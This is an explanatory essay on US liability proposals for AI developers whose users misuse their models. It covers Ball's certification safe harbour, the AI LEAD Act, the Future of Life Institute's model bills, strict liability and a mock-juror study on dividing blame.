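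For voice cloning, the useful check is the speaker's recorded consent. Fraudsters can use other software, so a single provider's precautions may prevent fewer scams than they seem to. But recording consent takes a willing speaker less than a minute, so the check is worthwhile even if it stops only a few scams. The main difficulty is with patients who have already lost their speech and want to rebuild a voice from old recordings, though a clinic could vouch for them. Congress may require consent by law. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give people the right to authorise digital copies of their voice or likeness and make some unauthorised users liable.

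The case for checked access is strongest in the last row, though cyber and biology differ. Someone who wants to misuse a virus still has to succeed in a laboratory, where the trial's novices mostly failed. Attack code that already works doesn't require that step, so better help with cyberattacks may lead to harm more directly. But millions of people have computers to defend, while few have any reason to work with dangerous viruses. A checked-access programme for cyber should therefore admit many more people than one for biology, including the lone volunteer who maintains widely used software, and the provider should offer ordinary defensive help without checks.

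A credential doesn't remove the risk. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can bypass verification and monitoring, so providers still need some filters for vetted users and a record of what those users do. A check by one provider also has limited reach in biology. Chan and colleagues describe an assessment of 57 leading biological AI tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source, so no check would reach all their users.

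### Ball's safe harbour

Some reformers would rather not have juries draw this line. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed an alternative shortly before he took that job. Under the plan in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that earned a certificate would be immune from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

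The certifying bodies would decide which precautions a developer needs. Ball's list of possible safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests and resisting attempts to get around the rules, but not identity checks. A certifier could presumably add vetted access for the riskiest capabilities.

Ball's best argument is that an AI developer could foresee almost any wrong, because intelligence contributes to nearly everything people do, whereas a railway can cause only certain kinds of accident. He compares AI with electricity and telephones, whose suppliers aren't liable for their customers' crimes. He also doubts that lawsuits would produce good standards, because most cases end in settlement or dismissal and leave no precedent. He writes that about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

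The main objection is that the safe harbour would stop injured strangers from suing a careless but certified developer in tort. A reader of Ball's earlier essay, *How Should AI Liability Work?*, pointed out that the central question is what a careless developer owes to someone with whom it has no contract. If a certified company carelessly left out a filter, the woman in the holiday picture could sue only her former partner, even if she could otherwise have proved her claim against the company. The comparison with a telephone company is also weak when the model itself makes the harmful picture.

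As a compromise, Ball suggests that the immunity could stop at $500 million of property damage or a set number of deaths, or become a presumption of reasonable care that a claimant may rebut. The second version is much easier to defend, because it rewards precautions while still allowing some victims of ordinary carelessness to be compensated. To discourage developers from choosing a lenient certifier, he would let the government revoke the certifier's licence, which would remove the protection from all its clients. The Dispatch points out that developers will join only if they fear the courts, so a certificate's appeal depends on the courts remaining unpredictable.

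Lawmakers have taken up versions of the idea. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that the nonprofit Fathom planned to bring back a California bill based on voluntary certification, with changes to the legal protection it offered. Congressman Sam Liccardo, in *AI doesn't need regulator, it needs referee*, proposes that a federal centre define the best safety practices for each category of risk. Models that met them would be shielded from state-law liability for that category. This could work fairly well for deciding between open and checked access, since a model might meet the standards for fraud but not those for biology. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports a stricter bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that would require outside verification of the most powerful models.

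### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would instead make it easier to sue AI developers. It would treat every AI system as a product and create a federal claim against developers for careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about the product. A developer would also be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous system, even if it had taken all possible care. This would cover harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as from use.

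The bill doesn't say when a provider must check its users. A claimant in a careless-design case would have to show a reasonable alternative design, which could be an age check or a filter, unless the existing design was manifestly unreasonable. For warnings, courts would presume that a danger is not obvious to anyone under 18. That would give a company with many teenage users a reason to find out who they are.

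The bill's definition of harm may matter most for the woman in the holiday picture. It includes injury to reputation and emotional distress, so she would no longer need to show bodily injury. Her former partner would also be liable, because the bill makes deployers liable for intentional misuse and its definition of a deployer includes someone who uses a system for personal purposes.

The sponsors' best argument for the Hawley-Durbin bill is that companies will build safer products if victims can sue them, as Durbin says in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. The bill would also settle the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product. The main objection is that it is too broad. It covers a small firm's spelling checker as well as the most powerful model, and under its wording a claimant who relies on strict liability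 may not need to prove an alternative design. National Law Review also questions the bill's fairness, because it would apply to harm that happened before it became law. In February 2026, an Illinois senator introduced a similar bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026).

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a narrower bill for states to adopt, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, which covers only the most capable general models. It is the only one of these proposals that expressly lists access controls among the factors courts should consider when deciding whether a model is defective. These controls include authentication, monitoring and limits on use, and they must be "appropriate to the model's risk profile". Courts would also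 consider whether the safeguards against misuse are reasonably hard to get round, how the developer tested the model, and whether the developer gave adequate warnings.

One of the bill's best features is that this wording allows for tiered access, since a court could expect strict checks on a biology capability and none on a tool for writing letters. Another is that it takes account of how little an outsider can know about a model by requiring developers to keep their test results and incident reports for at least six years. A court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

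A provider can't tell from a list of factors how much it must do. After every injury, a claimant could name one more check that the company had left out, and following the best current practice would not be a complete defence, so a cautious provider might check everyone. The bill is also hard on developers who publish their models. A developer remains responsible when someone removes the safeguards from a downloaded copy, if it should have known that publication would make this possible. Ball warns that any liability for misuse would in practice be strict for such developers, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers can always take more precautions. Supporters could answer that a developer who gives up control has chosen that risk.

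### Ordinary negligence or strict liability

Ball himself makes part of the case for relying on ordinary tort law. Judges can respond to harms as they occur, whereas legislators may write rules for dangers that never arrive. He accepts that tort law is appropriate for most injuries from everyday AI use, and objects mainly to using it against developers when their customers misuse AI. Under ordinary negligence, courts would draw the line between open and checked access based on the evidence, and could move it when checks improve. But a company may wait years for a ruling, and the victims of the last eight wrongdoers in the example would still get nothing.

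Strict liability would compensate them. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would impose it on developers of the most advanced models. The institute argues that these developers could cause a catastrophe, yet face almost none of the accountability that applies to less dangerous activities. The law professor Gabriel Weil has also argued for strict liability, with compulsory insurance and punitive damages in cases that nearly became disasters.

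A further advantage is that juries don't have to decide which check the provider should have made. In the example, a provider with only a filter would owe $20 million. It would add the narrow check, which costs $60,000 and reduces that bill by $12 million, but it wouldn't spend $30 million to check everyone for the same saving. However, the provider would tend to ignore its users' losses, just as a court might under the traditional negligence test. If each wrongdoer did $3 million of damage and no narrow check were possible, the provider would check all 10 million users for a net saving of $6 million, even though the users who left because of the check would lose $10 million.

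Opponents worry more about insurance. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, when liability had become broad and unpredictable, makers of vaccines and sports equipment struggled to find affordable insurance. Strict liability for every crime a chatbot made slightly easier could have the same effect, and large companies would survive it better than small ones. The proposal is easier to defend for a few capabilities whose misuse could kill many people. Even then, the threat of damages may not deter companies enough, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Ball also thinks managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme losses.

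### How mock jurors divide the blame

A provider's liability also depends on how a jury divides fault among everyone involved. Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a jury finds the provider 20% at fault and a penniless user 80%. The victim can collect $20,000 from the provider in states with proportionate liability, but the full $100,000 under joint and several liability.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 US adults to act as jurors in two of four invented cases. In one case, a fan used several tools, including one AI, to make fake recordings of an internet personality crying that she had been kidnapped. He shared them with other fans. A scammer played one to her husband, who sent $100,000 without calling her. The police couldn't tell which tool had made that recording.

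In at least one case, 36% of the participants put some of the blame on the AI system itself. The researchers then told all participants that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user rather than all of it to the provider. Some of that shift came from increasing everyone else's share in proportion. But in 27% of the answers that the researchers could rescale this way, the victim or the user received more blame than a proportional increase would explain.

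Describing an AI system as if it acted by itself may help the company that built it. One participant assigned the system's share of the blame to its maker, reasoning that the creator should bear the burden if the machine can't. Others blamed a victim for trusting too easily.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether people would change their findings to suit the financial result once they knew it. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold at which the law would sharply change what the victim received, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. Because jurors seem unlikely to invent fault just to make the company pay, they recommend joint and several liability for companies and users who are careless with generative AI.

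Real jurors hear evidence for days and argue with one another, whereas these participants worked alone online from a one-paragraph story. All had at least a bachelor's degree. More importantly, nobody in the four cases whose fault they judged had meant to do harm, so the results are weak evidence of how jurors would treat a former partner who sets out to humiliate someone. They would probably assign most of the fault to him. Under section 14 of the American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment, a company that carelessly failed to protect someone from a specific intentional wrong must also pay the wrongdoer's share. Not every state follows that rule. In a state that divides damages by fault instead, the woman in the holiday picture might recover only a small part of her loss from the provider, even if she proved that it should have built a filter.
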